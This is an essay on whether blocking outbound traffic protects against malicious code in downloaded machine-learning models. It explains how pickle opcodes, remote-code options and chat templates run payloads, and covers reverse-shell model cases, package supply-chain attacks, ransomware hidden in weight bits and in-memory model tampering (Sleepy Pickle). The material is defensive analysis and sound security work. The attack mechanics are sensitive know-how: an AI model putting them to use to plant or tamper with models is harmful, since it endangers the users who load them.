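# Is Blocking Outbound Network Traffic an Adequate Control Against Malicious Code in Downloaded Machine-Learning Models?

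## How a downloaded model can run code, and what an egress block does

Instead of training a machine-learning model themselves, developers often download one from a model hub, a public website where anyone can publish models for others to reuse. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

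Some model files can run code on the machine that loads them. Attackers have exploited this by publishing models with a payload, meaning harmful code in the model file or in the files that accompany it. Payloads on public hubs have stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of victims' machines.

Egress blocking is a common defence that leaves the files alone and refuses some or all of the connections that start inside a machine or network and go out. Code that cannot connect to the outside cannot fetch orders from its operator or exfiltrate data, which means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. How much protection this gives depends on how the code comes to run and when the block takes effect.

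### What a model download contains

Most of a downloaded model consists of weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A small configuration file records the shape of the network, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the usual procedure, in which the user calls `from_pretrained`, a function in Transformers, the company's software library for loading and running models. The function downloads the configuration and the weights, builds an empty network of the right shape and copies the weights into it. The code that builds the network normally comes with the library, so the repository (the model's folder on the hub) doesn't need to supply any.

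If the library does not include the network's design, the publisher also adds Python files that define it. Conversational language models usually come with a chat template too, a small script that formats each prompt before the model processes it.

### Weights saved as a pickle

PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, has traditionally saved weights as a pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file and rebuilding them later. Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar* found that pickle-based files made up 83.5% of the Hugging Face models it counted in March 2023, but the count left out safetensors, a newer format that stores only numbers and descriptive data. The share has probably fallen since, because the Transformers library now loads the safetensors version of a model wherever the repository has one. A 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new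 AI/ML pickle file scanner*, still describes the major frameworks' use of pickle as pervasive.

The danger is that a pickle stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, which the loading program carries out in order. An earlier Trail of Bits post, *Never a dill moment*, calls the part of Python that runs these instructions the Pickle Machine, and traces how it loads a harmless pickled list containing the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary that maps 3 to 4.

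The machine keeps its values on a stack, a pile where each instruction adds something to the top or takes something off. It first adds an empty list and a marker, then the number 1, the text "2", an empty dictionary, and the numbers 3 and 4. The next instruction removes the 3 and the 4 and enters them in the dictionary. Another removes everything above the marker and appends it to the list. Finally, the STOP instruction returns the top item on the stack, which is now the finished list.

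Nothing in that sequence could hurt anyone. The machine has no loops or conditional branches, and it cannot even do arithmetic. Two of its instructions reach outside it, however. GLOBAL imports a function or class from a Python module and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Programmers need both for legitimate reasons, for instance to rebuild objects of a class they wrote themselves. In a harmful pickle the sequence runs like this:

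1. GLOBAL imports a function that can run commands, such as the one that passes a line of text to the operating system.
2. The following instructions put the text of a command on the stack as the function's argument.
3. REDUCE calls the function. The command runs at this moment, in the middle of loading, with the rights of the user who started the program.
4. Any remaining instructions build the weights in the ordinary way.

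The documentation for Python's *pickle* demonstrates the first three steps with a command that only prints a greeting. It also includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

A pickle stores functions by name only, so an attacker cannot put the code of a new function into the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how an attacker can get around this limit. The attacker names `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs source code given to it as text, and supplies the source as a string. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the injected line ran first, and the loader then returned the original data intact. The user notices nothing because the machine returns only the top item on the stack, and the result of the injected call stays below it. GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE because, as Trail of Bits point out, importing a module runs the code in it.

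### Python files in the repository

Some publishers have a good reason to distribute code. A team that invents a new attention mechanism, or a new way of encoding word positions, cannot express it in a configuration file, so it adds Python files with names such as `modeling_` or `configuration_` followed by the model's name. Without this code, every user would have to reimplement the design from a description.

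Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default. With the option on, the library downloads the files and imports them when it loads the model. According to Siddiq and colleagues, the code then runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. An attacker doesn't need the pickle format, because the payload can be plain Python where the user expects to find it.

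Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, another hub, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub depended on such code. The great majority of these publishers presumably mean no harm. The Hugging Face figure may understate how often users encounter such code, because the study counted repositories, not downloads. DeepSeek-R1, among the best-known open models of 2025, is one of the study's examples of a model that users load with `trust_remote_code`. The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face grew from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

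A familiar name on a repository is weak evidence that its code is safe. An attacker can copy a good model, alter its code and publish it as an improved version, or take over a respected publisher's account. Siddiq and colleagues also consider tampering with the copy that the library keeps on the user's disk. The payload may then run on every later load without further traffic to the hub. Hugging Face advises users to request a specific revision of the repository by its commit hash, so that later changes to the code do not reach them. This helps only if the chosen revision was clean.

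### Chat templates

A chat template converts the separate messages of a conversation into the single stretch of text that a language model reads. It specifies, for instance, which markers go before a user's message and which go before the model's reply. Publishers commonly write templates in Jinja2, a small language that mixes fixed text with variables and simple logic. GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally, stores the template in a metadata field next to the weights.

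A program can render such a template in a restricted environment, where the template has no access to the rest of Python, but some programs have omitted the restriction. MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes this problem in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models. Versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 rendered the template without restrictions, so an attacker could write a template that ran any code they chose.

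The same mistake turned up two years later in SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the details in April 2026. An attacker prepares a GGUF file with a harmful template, and the victim loads it into the server. The code runs later, when someone asks the server to rank documents by their relevance to a query and it renders the template. CERT/CC received no answer from SGLang's maintainers and knew of no patch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that a fix has since appeared.

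These flaws complicate an earlier assessment of GGUF in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which compared 15 model formats and listed GGUF among those with no known way of injecting code. The weights in a GGUF file are only numbers, and the fault lay in the programs that rendered the template, but that distinction makes little difference to the person who loads the file.

A pickle runs its payload during loading, so a trial load on a sealed-off test machine exposes only that machine. A harmful template, as in the SGLang case, can stay inactive during the trial and run later on the production server, which may have much wider network access.

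### The grades of egress block

"Blocking outbound traffic" covers several quite different arrangements, which vary in what the firewall reads from a connection before deciding whether to allow it. Vercel (in *Sandbox firewall*) and E2B, which rent out closed-off virtual machines, called sandboxes, for running untrusted code, both describe their rules in enough detail to compare. Both allow all outbound traffic until the customer restricts it.

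The least strict grade filters traffic by address and port. Every internet connection goes to a numeric address and a port, a number that by convention indicates the kind of service, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic. The firewall checks both against a list. This works for any protocol, including those that never carry a domain name. But an address reveals little about who is using it, because hosting companies put many unrelated customers behind shared addresses and rent the same server to one customer after another. Rapid7 described harmful PyTorch files on Hugging Face, including one with a payload that contacted a command server, the machine from which an attacker sends orders, through Cloudflare Tunnel. That service relays traffic over Cloudflare's own network, so the destination address belongs to Cloudflare, not the attacker.

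Rules on domain names are stricter, at least when they use an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others. The firewall can check the name at two points, the first of which is the name lookup. Before connecting, a program normally asks a DNS server to translate a name such as huggingface.co into a numeric address, and that server can refuse any name that is not on the list. A program that already has the numeric address makes no lookup, so a filter that works only on lookups cannot block it.

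The second point is the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens an encrypted connection. The program sends the name of the server in an unencrypted field, the Server Name Indication, and the firewall compares this name with the list. Vercel's firewall then passes an ordinary permitted connection along without decrypting it, so it can't see the page requested, the account in use or the data going out. Where one set of servers hosts many sites, a program can also get around the check by sending a permitted name in the handshake and requesting a different site inside the encrypted request. Vercel notes that many hosting providers reject such requests, but its own firewall does not stop them by default.

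Domain rules also don't cover all traffic. E2B applies them to unencrypted web traffic on port 80 and encrypted traffic on port 443, and uses only address rules on every other port. When a customer uses any domain rule, E2B also allows all traffic to a public DNS server by default so that lookups work.

Under network isolation, the strictest grade of egress block, the workload cannot open any outside connection. Vercel's version also blocks DNS lookups, and E2B's is equivalent to a rule that denies every address. Because the firewall doesn't have to tell good traffic from bad, an attacker gains nothing by disguising a connection. A team has to download the model and anything else it needs first, then turn on isolation before loading the model. Vercel makes this possible within a single sandbox by letting customers change the rules while it is running.

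A firewall at any of these grades cannot monitor activity inside the machine. The code can read files, change them or start other programs, and the firewall has nothing to examine unless the code opens a connection.

### The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026

On 27 March 2026, a user named NoSpaceAvailable uploaded to Hugging Face what purported to be a version of Qwen2, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the discoverers' report, the user made 12 commits in two sessions over two days, as if adjusting the payload. The configuration file described a Qwen2 network with 24 layers, whose weights would take up about 300 megabytes. The file that should have held the weights was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained a pickle with no weights in it.

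The discoverers came across the repository on 30 March and reported it to Hugging Face and to Amazon, whose cloud hosted the attacker's server. By then Hugging Face showed 108 downloads, and its scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report.

A victim would have triggered the attack with one ordinary line of Python that calls `from_pretrained` with the repository's name. Transformers reads the configuration, treats the model as a Qwen2 and passes the weights file to PyTorch. PyTorch executes the instructions in the file's pickle, which pass a one-line command to the operating system. The command starts a shell, the program that executes typed commands, and connects its input and output to port 11014 on a rented Amazon server in Singapore. This is a reverse shell, a connection opened from the victim's machine that lets the attacker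 type commands on it. If the server was listening, whoever ran it would have had the victim's permissions on that machine.

The number of victims was probably well below 108. People download files that they never load, and the report's remark that PyTorch loads this kind of file without difficulty is true only of some installations. The attacker used an old layout based on the TAR archive format. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* records that in PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, a file could run code even when the user had switched on the library's restricted loading mode. Alexander Lent traces that flaw to the TAR layout in a comment on Hanwate's (2025) bug report, *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*. From version 2.6.0 the restricted mode refuses such files, and Fedora adapted the fix for version 2.5.1, where the user gets an error message instead of a model. The attacker's code could therefore run only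 if the victim had an unpatched copy of PyTorch or loaded the file with the restriction off.

The discoverers do not name a victim or describe a firewall blocking the connection, but the address and port they published are enough to work out what different firewall rules would have done.

| Rule in force | What the firewall has to go on | The reverse shell |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open except known bad addresses | An Amazon address, presumably on no list before the report | Connects |
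| Any address, but only web ports 80 and 443 | Port 11014 | Refused |
| Any port, but only Amazon's Singapore address block | An address inside that block | Connects |
| Filter on name lookups only | Nothing, since the payload contains the numeric address | Connects |
| Domain allowlist, everything else refused | A connection with no server name, on a port outside the web ports | Refused |
| Network isolation | An attempt to connect | Refused |

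The third row describes an easy mistake. The attacker's server was in a block of 131,072 addresses that belongs to Amazon. A team that allowed outbound traffic to the whole block to reach its own storage there would also have allowed traffic to every other customer's server in the block, including the attacker's.

The port rule in the second row works only because this attacker picked an unusual port. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another Hugging Face repository, examined in May 2026. Its payload collected information about the machine, read sensitive files and made outbound connections over HTTPS. HTTPS normally uses port 443, so a rule that allows web traffic would let those connections through.

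In all six rows, the firewall acts when the shell tries to connect. By then, PyTorch has already carried out the pickle's instructions, and a shell has started with the victim's rights. An egress block can therefore limit what the code does next, but it cannot prevent the code from running. It would not normally keep the file out either, because the team has chosen to allow connections to the hub that the model comes from.

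Blocking the connection would have defeated this particular attack, since the payload's command did nothing except open it. But the attacker could just as easily have put a different command in the same place. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* advises anyone who loaded the model to look for open connections to the Singapore server and for unexpected shell processes started by Python. On a machine with a working block, the search for connections would normally find nothing, but the search for processes might still find the shell.

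## The argument that blocking outbound traffic is enough

The fake Qwen2 attack would have failed on any machine that could not reach the attacker's server. People who rely on egress blocking expect most serious attacks to have the same weakness. At its strongest, their argument has three premises:

1. The serious harm needs an outbound connection. An attacker gains from a compromised machine mainly by taking data out of it or by sending it orders. Orders usually need an outbound connection too, because most firewalls already refuse connections that start outside. The attacker has to wait for the victim's machine to call, and then reply.
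2. The rules stop the connections that matter. A typical workload contacts a few known destinations, and the attacker's server is not one of them, so an allowlist refuses it.
3. The workload can run with the rules in place. If it can't, the team will sooner or later loosen the rules or turn them off.

If all three hold, a payload may run, but it achieves little. Chase writes in *Protecting Your Workloads with Egress Filtering* that compromised software can still execute "but it has nowhere to send what it collects". Chase's company, Namespace, sells build machines (computers that automatically assemble and test software) with egress filtering.

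The argument appeals mainly because blocking outbound traffic does not require anyone to recognise the attack. A scanner has to identify the harmful file, and a blocklist has to include the attacker's address. An allowlist blocks connections to every unlisted server, including an attacker's server that nobody has identified.

The best evidence comes from attacks on ordinary software rather than on models. The comparison is reasonable because malicious code in a software package runs with the user's permissions, as it does in a pickle file.

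### The SolarWinds case

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. The backdoor contacted a server on the internet, and the intruders then chose which of the exposed networks to enter.

US Senator Ron Wyden later asked whether a firewall could have prevented this. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, replied in a letter of 3 June 2021 that blocking all outbound internet traffic at the firewall "would have neutralized the malware." CISA had also seen victim networks configured this way, where the firewall blocked the connection attempts and no further exploitation followed.

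All three premises seem to have held for Orion. The backdoor was useless to the intruders until it contacted them, and a complete block left it no permitted route to the internet. Orion could also have kept working behind the block. According to Wyden's question, SolarWinds' chief executive had said that Orion servers did not need to connect to unknown servers and gained only limited functions from contacting SolarWinds itself.

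The networks that blocked outbound traffic are limited evidence that blocking works. CISA did not say how many there were, and most exposed organisations escaped further exploitation, so a network without a block also had a good chance of escaping it. CISA put the number of potentially exposed organisations at nearly 18,000, while CyberScoop reported that the campaign infiltrated at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The way the backdoor worked is better evidence, because the intruders could not activate a copy of the backdoor that never contacted them. CyberScoop reported that SolarWinds itself believed properly configured firewalls would have prevented this second stage of the attack.

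The letter also supports the claim that blocking outbound traffic can work without recognising the attack. While the intrusions were under way, the government's intrusion detection system, EINSTEIN, had no known signs of the attack to look for. CISA knew of no agency or company whose tools for spotting unusual network behaviour would have detected or prevented the incident.

In its answer, CISA cautioned that the measure does not work against every type of intrusion, and that some agencies may find it infeasible because of what their systems have to do. Elsewhere in the letter, it endorsed advice from two other US agencies, NIST and the NSA, to refuse all traffic except what an organisation needs. But it considered ordering specific configurations across the government impractical, because each agency has its own operational requirements. Security practitioners quoted by SC Magazine also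 said that the block alone would not have kept the intruders out, and that it would involve a large number of separate firewall policies.

The answer also concerned a complete block on internet connections from a server that hardly needed any, so it is weaker support for an allowlist on a machine that needs several. A block at the edge of a network also does not prevent connections between machines inside it.

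### The Axios package

Two attacks on software packages in March 2026 show more precisely which steps blocking outbound traffic would have stopped. The later attack involved Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests that is downloaded over 100 million times a week. On 31 March, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish two harmful versions on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

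*Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a reply on a security mailing list, reproduces the maintainer's account of the takeover. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. The "update" was a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer and, through it, the npm account.

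The attacker hardly touched Axios itself. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that the source code of one harmful version was identical to the previous release. The attacker had only added a dependency, meaning another package that npm installs along with Axios. npm automatically ran a script in that package, which worked as follows:

1. The script identified the operating system.
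2. It downloaded a matching remote-access program from port 8000 of a server at sfrclak.com, and started it.
3. The program sent the server a list of the files in the user's main folders.
4. It then contacted the server every 60 seconds to report on the machine and collect commands.

The remote-access program was not in the package, and the download and every later step need an outside connection. Kurmi (2026), in *axios Compromised on npm*, found that on Linux the script starts the program only if the download has succeeded. If the server is out of reach, the script ends without an error message and npm reports a normal installation. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, sells egress control, but this finding is based on the script's published code.

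The script would have left some traces even if a firewall had blocked its download. On Windows, it copies PowerShell, Microsoft's command program, under another program's name before attempting the download. The copy is harmless by itself, but it would remain on the machine. Because the installation appears to succeed, the team might learn of the attack only from the firewall's log.

A block that is already in place also has the advantage of speed. In Kurmi's test, the first connection came within two seconds of the start of installation. The security company Huntress detected the first infections 89 seconds after the package went live and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers, according to VentureBeat (2026). npm took about three hours to remove the harmful versions. Vercel's *Axios package compromise and remediation steps* (2026) records that the company responded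 to the attack by blocking its build machines from reaching the attacker's server. That rule could protect only later installations, whereas an allowlist already in place would have refused the first connection.

There is little reported evidence of a block stopping the attack. In *Behind the Scenes*, Sharma (2026) recalls a developer on a public call who said their cluster had installed the harmful version but their firewall had blocked the server, and who asked whether that was enough. Sharma, who also writes for StepSecurity, gives no details of the firewall's rules or of any later investigation.

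The attacker's mistakes also limited the damage. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux program sent its list of files and then crashed in containers, the sealed-off packages in which many servers and build machines run software. The Windows program never started its main function. Some victims without a block therefore lost little, so the number of infections is a poor measure of the loss a block would have prevented.

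### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use language models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two harmful versions to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI hosted the files. Many of the downloads were presumably automatic, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

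Unlike the Axios script, the LiteLLM packages contained the program that stole the data. It searched the machine for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that did not belong to the LiteLLM project. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the program then installed a service to keep itself running and checked a second domain for further programs to execute.

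An allowlist of exact domain names would have blocked both connections. A build that installs LiteLLM needs PyPI, and a running application needs its model providers, but neither needs the domains these attacks contacted. A rule on ports would have stopped only the Axios script, since the LiteLLM payload used ordinary encrypted web traffic. The payload's domain name might also have misled someone reviewing blocked connections and deciding which to permit.

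Keeping the credentials on the machine would have protected other people too. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen publishing tokens to compromise more packages, which then steal more tokens. LiteLLM was itself a victim of this cycle because its build process used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised five days earlier.

The malicious code in the Trivy attack could send stolen data out through GitHub, which many builds cannot work without. Datadog Security Labs found that if the code could not send the data to the attackers' first choice of server, it looked for a GitHub token on the victim's machine, used it to create a public repository and uploaded the data there. The firewall vendor Aviatrix claims that the stolen data went to a server that no legitimate build would ever need to reach, but that is accurate only for the first server. Aviatrix concedes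 that a plain list of permitted domains would have missed some attacks.

The LiteLLM payload also casts doubt on the premise that serious harm needs an outbound connection. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the team that first reported the malware to PyPI, describes how it spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines. If the payload found a suitable access token, it read the secrets stored for the whole group and tried to start a container with extensive rights on every machine. These steps use only the internal network. The team noticed the malware because a bug made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, which needs no network.

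Waiting a few days before installing new versions would also have stopped both package attacks, because registries removed the harmful packages within hours. PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore any version published within the last few days, and gives three days as an example. That might not have been long enough for the fake Qwen2 model, which was online for about three days before it was discovered.

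### Whether normal work fits the rules

For the third premise, Chase claims that a build machine usually needs only the site that holds its source code, one or two package registries and any other services the job calls, so the list of permitted domains is short and stable in most cases. Chase gives no figures, but the Axios attack provides a little support. In a build of Backstage, a widely used open-source project, StepSecurity's monitoring tool flagged the connection to the attacker's server because no earlier run of that job had contacted it.

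GitHub, which runs build machines for a great many projects, apparently expects such rules to be workable. GitHub (2026) named credential theft through unrestricted network access as a problem and planned enforceable network boundaries for these machines. Robert describes the plan as a firewall that at first only observes traffic, so a team can see what its jobs contact before enforcing any rules.

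Strict outbound rules should be easier to apply when loading a model than when installing a package. An installer has to contact a registry during the same process that runs the package's script, but a team can finish downloading a model before cutting off the machine's network access.

### Network isolation in Amazon SageMaker

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for training and running models, applies this separation automatically. It runs the customer's code in a container that can reach the internet by default. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) warns that harmful code in a public library could use this access to send the customer's data to a remote host. The customer can turn on network isolation with a single setting when creating a training job or a model. A training job then runs as follows:

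1. The customer specifies the input data in the job's definition.
2. SageMaker's own processes, which run outside the container, download the data from S3, Amazon's storage service, and make it available to the container.
3. The container trains the model. It cannot make outbound calls to any service, including S3, and it has no AWS credentials, the keys that give access to the customer's Amazon account.
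4. SageMaker's processes upload the results to S3 and send the logs to Amazon's monitoring service.

Because separate processes transfer the data, the block on outbound traffic needs no exceptions. If the container had to fetch its own data, the rules would have to allow connections to S3, which also stores data for Amazon's other customers, possibly including the attacker. The container would also need credentials, which a payload could steal or use. Under isolation, only Amazon's own processes have access to S3 and the credentials, so the customer doesn't have to trust the code in the container with either.

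Isolation also leaves less room for mistakes than placing the container in a private network and restricting that network's internet access, which AWS cautions customers may configure incorrectly. According to AWS's *How does my SageMaker container access Amazon S3 data and push logs*, SageMaker normally creates two network interfaces in the private network, one for the container and one for S3. When isolation is also on, SageMaker does not create the container's interface, so the payload has no network connection to misuse.

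Amazon requires network isolation for training jobs and models that use resources from AWS Marketplace, where customers obtain software from outside sellers. These customers are in a similar position to someone who loads a stranger's model from a hub. The requirement is good evidence that many models can run without a network connection, but it doesn't establish that Amazon considers isolation sufficient by itself.

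Isolation still leaves some gaps. When a training job uses several machines, their containers can still communicate with one another. SageMaker is also designed to save the container's output outside it, so a payload could corrupt the trained model that gets saved. Two of Amazon's ready-made containers do not support isolation because they need direct access to S3, which shows that a complete block can also prevent legitimate work.

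### A test for "adequate"

People can agree about all of these cases and still disagree about whether a block is adequate, because "adequate" has no fixed meaning. One way to test adequacy is to ask how much loss remains with the block in place.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost, over some period such as a year. For each kind of harm *i*, let *Lᵢ* be the expected loss without the block and *pᵢ* the share of that loss that the block prevents. The residual loss *R* is the sum of what remains:

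*R = Σ Lᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)*

The figures in the following example are illustrative, not measured. "Local damage" here means damage the payload does without outside instructions, such as deleting files.

| Kind of harm | Share of expected loss without a block | Share the block prevents | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data and credentials | 60% | 90% | 6.0% |
| Local damage | 25% | 0% | 25.0% |
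| Spread to other internal machines | 15% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 41.5% |

The block in this example prevents nine-tenths of the theft, but more than two-fifths of the original loss remains. Better rules would not help much, because most of the remaining loss comes from harms that the block does little to prevent. Even a block that prevented all theft would leave 35.5% of the original loss.

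The result depends heavily on what the machine holds and what it can reach. On a disposable machine with valuable data and few internal connections, theft might make up 95% of the expected loss, local damage 3% and internal spread 2%. The same block would then leave only 13.9% of that loss.

Whether any of these results is good enough depends on the loss that the organisation is prepared to accept. With that limit set in advance, three verdicts are possible:

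- The block is **adequate alone** if it brings the residual loss within the limit without any other control, and the necessary work can still go on.
- It is **adequate in combination** if the block and other controls together bring the loss within the limit, and the other controls would fail to do so without it.
- It is **useful** if it prevents more loss than it costs to run, even if the total stays above the limit.

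Suppose that the organisation in the table accepts up to 25% of the original loss. The block alone leaves 41.5%, so it is not adequate by itself. Adding reliable backups, which prevent 80% of the local damage, reduces the remaining loss to 21.5%. The backups without the block would leave 80%. The block is therefore adequate in combination with the backups. If the organisation accepted only 10%, the two controls together would not be adequate, but the block could still be well worth having.

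Each premise of the argument affects a different part of this calculation. If serious harm needs an outbound connection, most of the expected loss comes from kinds of harm that a block can reduce. If the rules stop the connections that matter, the block prevents a large share of that loss. If work can continue with the block in place, the rules stay in force. In the example, a team that lifted the block for a fifth of its exposure, perhaps to finish urgent jobs, would still face 53.2% of the expected loss instead of 41.5%.

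The shares in the third column can also change, because attackers can adapt to a firewall. The Trivy payload already had a second route, through GitHub, in case the first failed. If more attackers added such routes and the block's success rate against theft fell from 90% to 60%, the residual loss in the example would rise to 59.5%.

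## Harm that needs no outbound connection

Malicious code in a downloaded model needs an outbound connection to steal data or give an attacker remote control, but it can delete files or make the model mislead its users without one. The case for egress blocking overlooks this second group because it assumes that serious harm needs a connection.

### What known payloads needed from the network

The best-known count of harmful models dates from early 2024, when the software company JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads". According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item about the survey, around 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell and around 50% could hijack objects on the user's device. About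 95% were built with PyTorch and the rest with TensorFlow Keras.

The reverse shells need an outbound connection. The larger group is harder to sort, because "hijacking objects" describes only how a payload takes control. The payload might then send data to a server, delete a folder or display a joke. The survey therefore suggests that blocking outbound traffic would have defeated at least a fifth of these payloads, but it doesn't show how much higher the share could be.

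JFrog's statements differ on how many of the 100 models were malicious. In its post, JFrog says its count excludes false positives, but also describes most "malicious" payloads as attempts by researchers and bug hunters to get code to run. One of its examples only opens the calculator on a Mac. l33tdawg (2024), reposting a report from the news site Ars Technica, quotes an email in which JFrog called ten of the models "truly malicious". If around 20 models opened a reverse shell, at least half of them were not among those ten.

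The reverse shells that JFrog examined show why intent is hard to judge. The user baller423 uploaded a model that connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. A second account, star23, published a model with the same payload and a notice telling people not to download it. Users nevertheless reported another of star23's models in terms suggesting it had harmed them. JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake credentials and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day, and because no operator had sent commands, the reverse shell did the decoy no harm, as the premise would predict.

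*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) is more useful here because it accounts for every payload it found. The researchers loaded 12,973 models inside a container and recorded each one's calls to Python and the operating system. Their tracer flagged 86 files for actions such as opening a connection or starting another program. The researchers read the records and found that 72 of the files were harmless because they had only opened and closed a connection point on the machine itself. The other 14 contained planted code.

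| What the planted code did | Files | Did it need an outbound connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a reverse shell | 9 | Yes |
| Opened a web browser and printed a message | 3 | At most to load a page |
| Listed the files in a folder | 1 | No |
| Printed "pwnd!" | 1 | No |

All nine reverse shells used the same code with different addresses. The other five files did no damage, and their creators seem to have been experimenting. Every dangerous payload in this sample therefore needed an outbound connection. Tracing a model while it loads can miss a payload that waits for a certain date or event, but the researchers also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing malicious.

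Two other sources support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts on Hugging Face, which they classified mainly as remote control, information theft and proofs of concept. One of the scripts stole passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes Python packages that loaded a model file containing a payload, which collected information about the machine and sent it to an address on Alibaba's cloud.

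This is good evidence about the attacks people have found, but weaker evidence about what attackers would do if egress blocks became common. Many machines, including the rented sandboxes and SageMaker containers described earlier, allow all outbound traffic by default, so an attacker who wants passwords or remote control has had little reason to plan for a machine without a connection.

### Deleting or encrypting files

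A payload runs with the user's permissions, so it can delete or overwrite any file that the user can. A single command can do this without a network connection, so blocking outbound traffic does not stop an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

Ransomware is a better test of the premise because the attacker wants money. It encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. In December 2022, Wickens, Janus and Bonner of HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, showed in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* that a model file could carry a complete ransomware program. They used ResNet18, a small image-recognition model with about 44 megabytes of weights.

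They hid the program in the weights themselves. ResNet18 stores each weight as a 32-bit number, and the last few bits barely affect its value. Overwriting the last eight bits of one example weight changed it from −0.0078125 to about −0.0078127. The model's largest layers contain 2,359,296 weights each, so taking only three bits from every weight in one such layer makes room for

*2,359,296 × 3 ÷ 8 = 884,736 bytes*

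or about 885 kilobytes. Taking eight bits makes room for about 2.4 megabytes. Changes this small should have little effect on how well the model recognises images, so a user who tests the model would probably notice nothing.

The attack then works in four steps:

1. The attacker spreads the ransomware across the low bits of the weights.
2. The attacker adds instructions to the model's pickle, which run when a victim loads the file.
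3. These instructions watch PyTorch rebuild the weights, collect the hidden bits and check that the program is complete.
4. The program starts directly in memory. It never appears on the disk as a separate file, where antivirus software might recognise it.

For the demonstration, the team used a sample of Quantum, ransomware that first appeared in August 2021. Quantum started as soon as PyTorch loaded the model on their test machine. The Axios script would have failed behind a firewall because it had to download its main program, but this model file already contained everything the attack needed.

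Ransomware can also encrypt files without a connection. It can carry a public key, which locks files but cannot unlock them, while the attacker keeps the matching private key. A note on the screen tells the victim how to pay, which they can do from another device. Some ransomware contacts a server first, so whether a strain works offline depends on how its makers handle the keys. An egress block can still prevent the theft that often accompanies ransomware, in which attackers copy files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies.

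Defenders can limit this kind of harm by restricting what the payload can write to. If a container has read-only access to the training data and a small temporary disk, the payload can destroy only what is on that disk. A training job also has to save its results, but it can write them to storage that allows new files and prevents changes to existing ones. Backups protect against most of the remaining damage if the machine that loads the models cannot alter them, which rules out keeping them on a shared drive that the machine can write to.

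Wickens and colleagues recommend loading downloaded models in a secure sandbox, and never on a company laptop. A sandbox may also block egress, but in this case the protection comes from its limited access to files. Read-only storage and backups are separate controls that would work just as well on a machine with open internet access.

### Changing the model in memory

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) acknowledges that sandboxing, firewalls and egress control can keep an ordinary pickle payload from seriously damaging the machine that loads it or stealing its data. An attacker who publishes a harmful pickle also doesn't know what kind of machine that will be. The post introduces a technique called Sleepy Pickle, which gets around these obstacles by attacking the model, since the model is present wherever the file loads.

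As the pickle loads, its instructions change the model in memory by altering some of the model's weights or replacing functions that the program uses to run it. The attack leaves no trace on disk beyond the original pickle, so comparing stored copies of the model does not reveal the change. Trail of Bits built three demonstrations of this attack.

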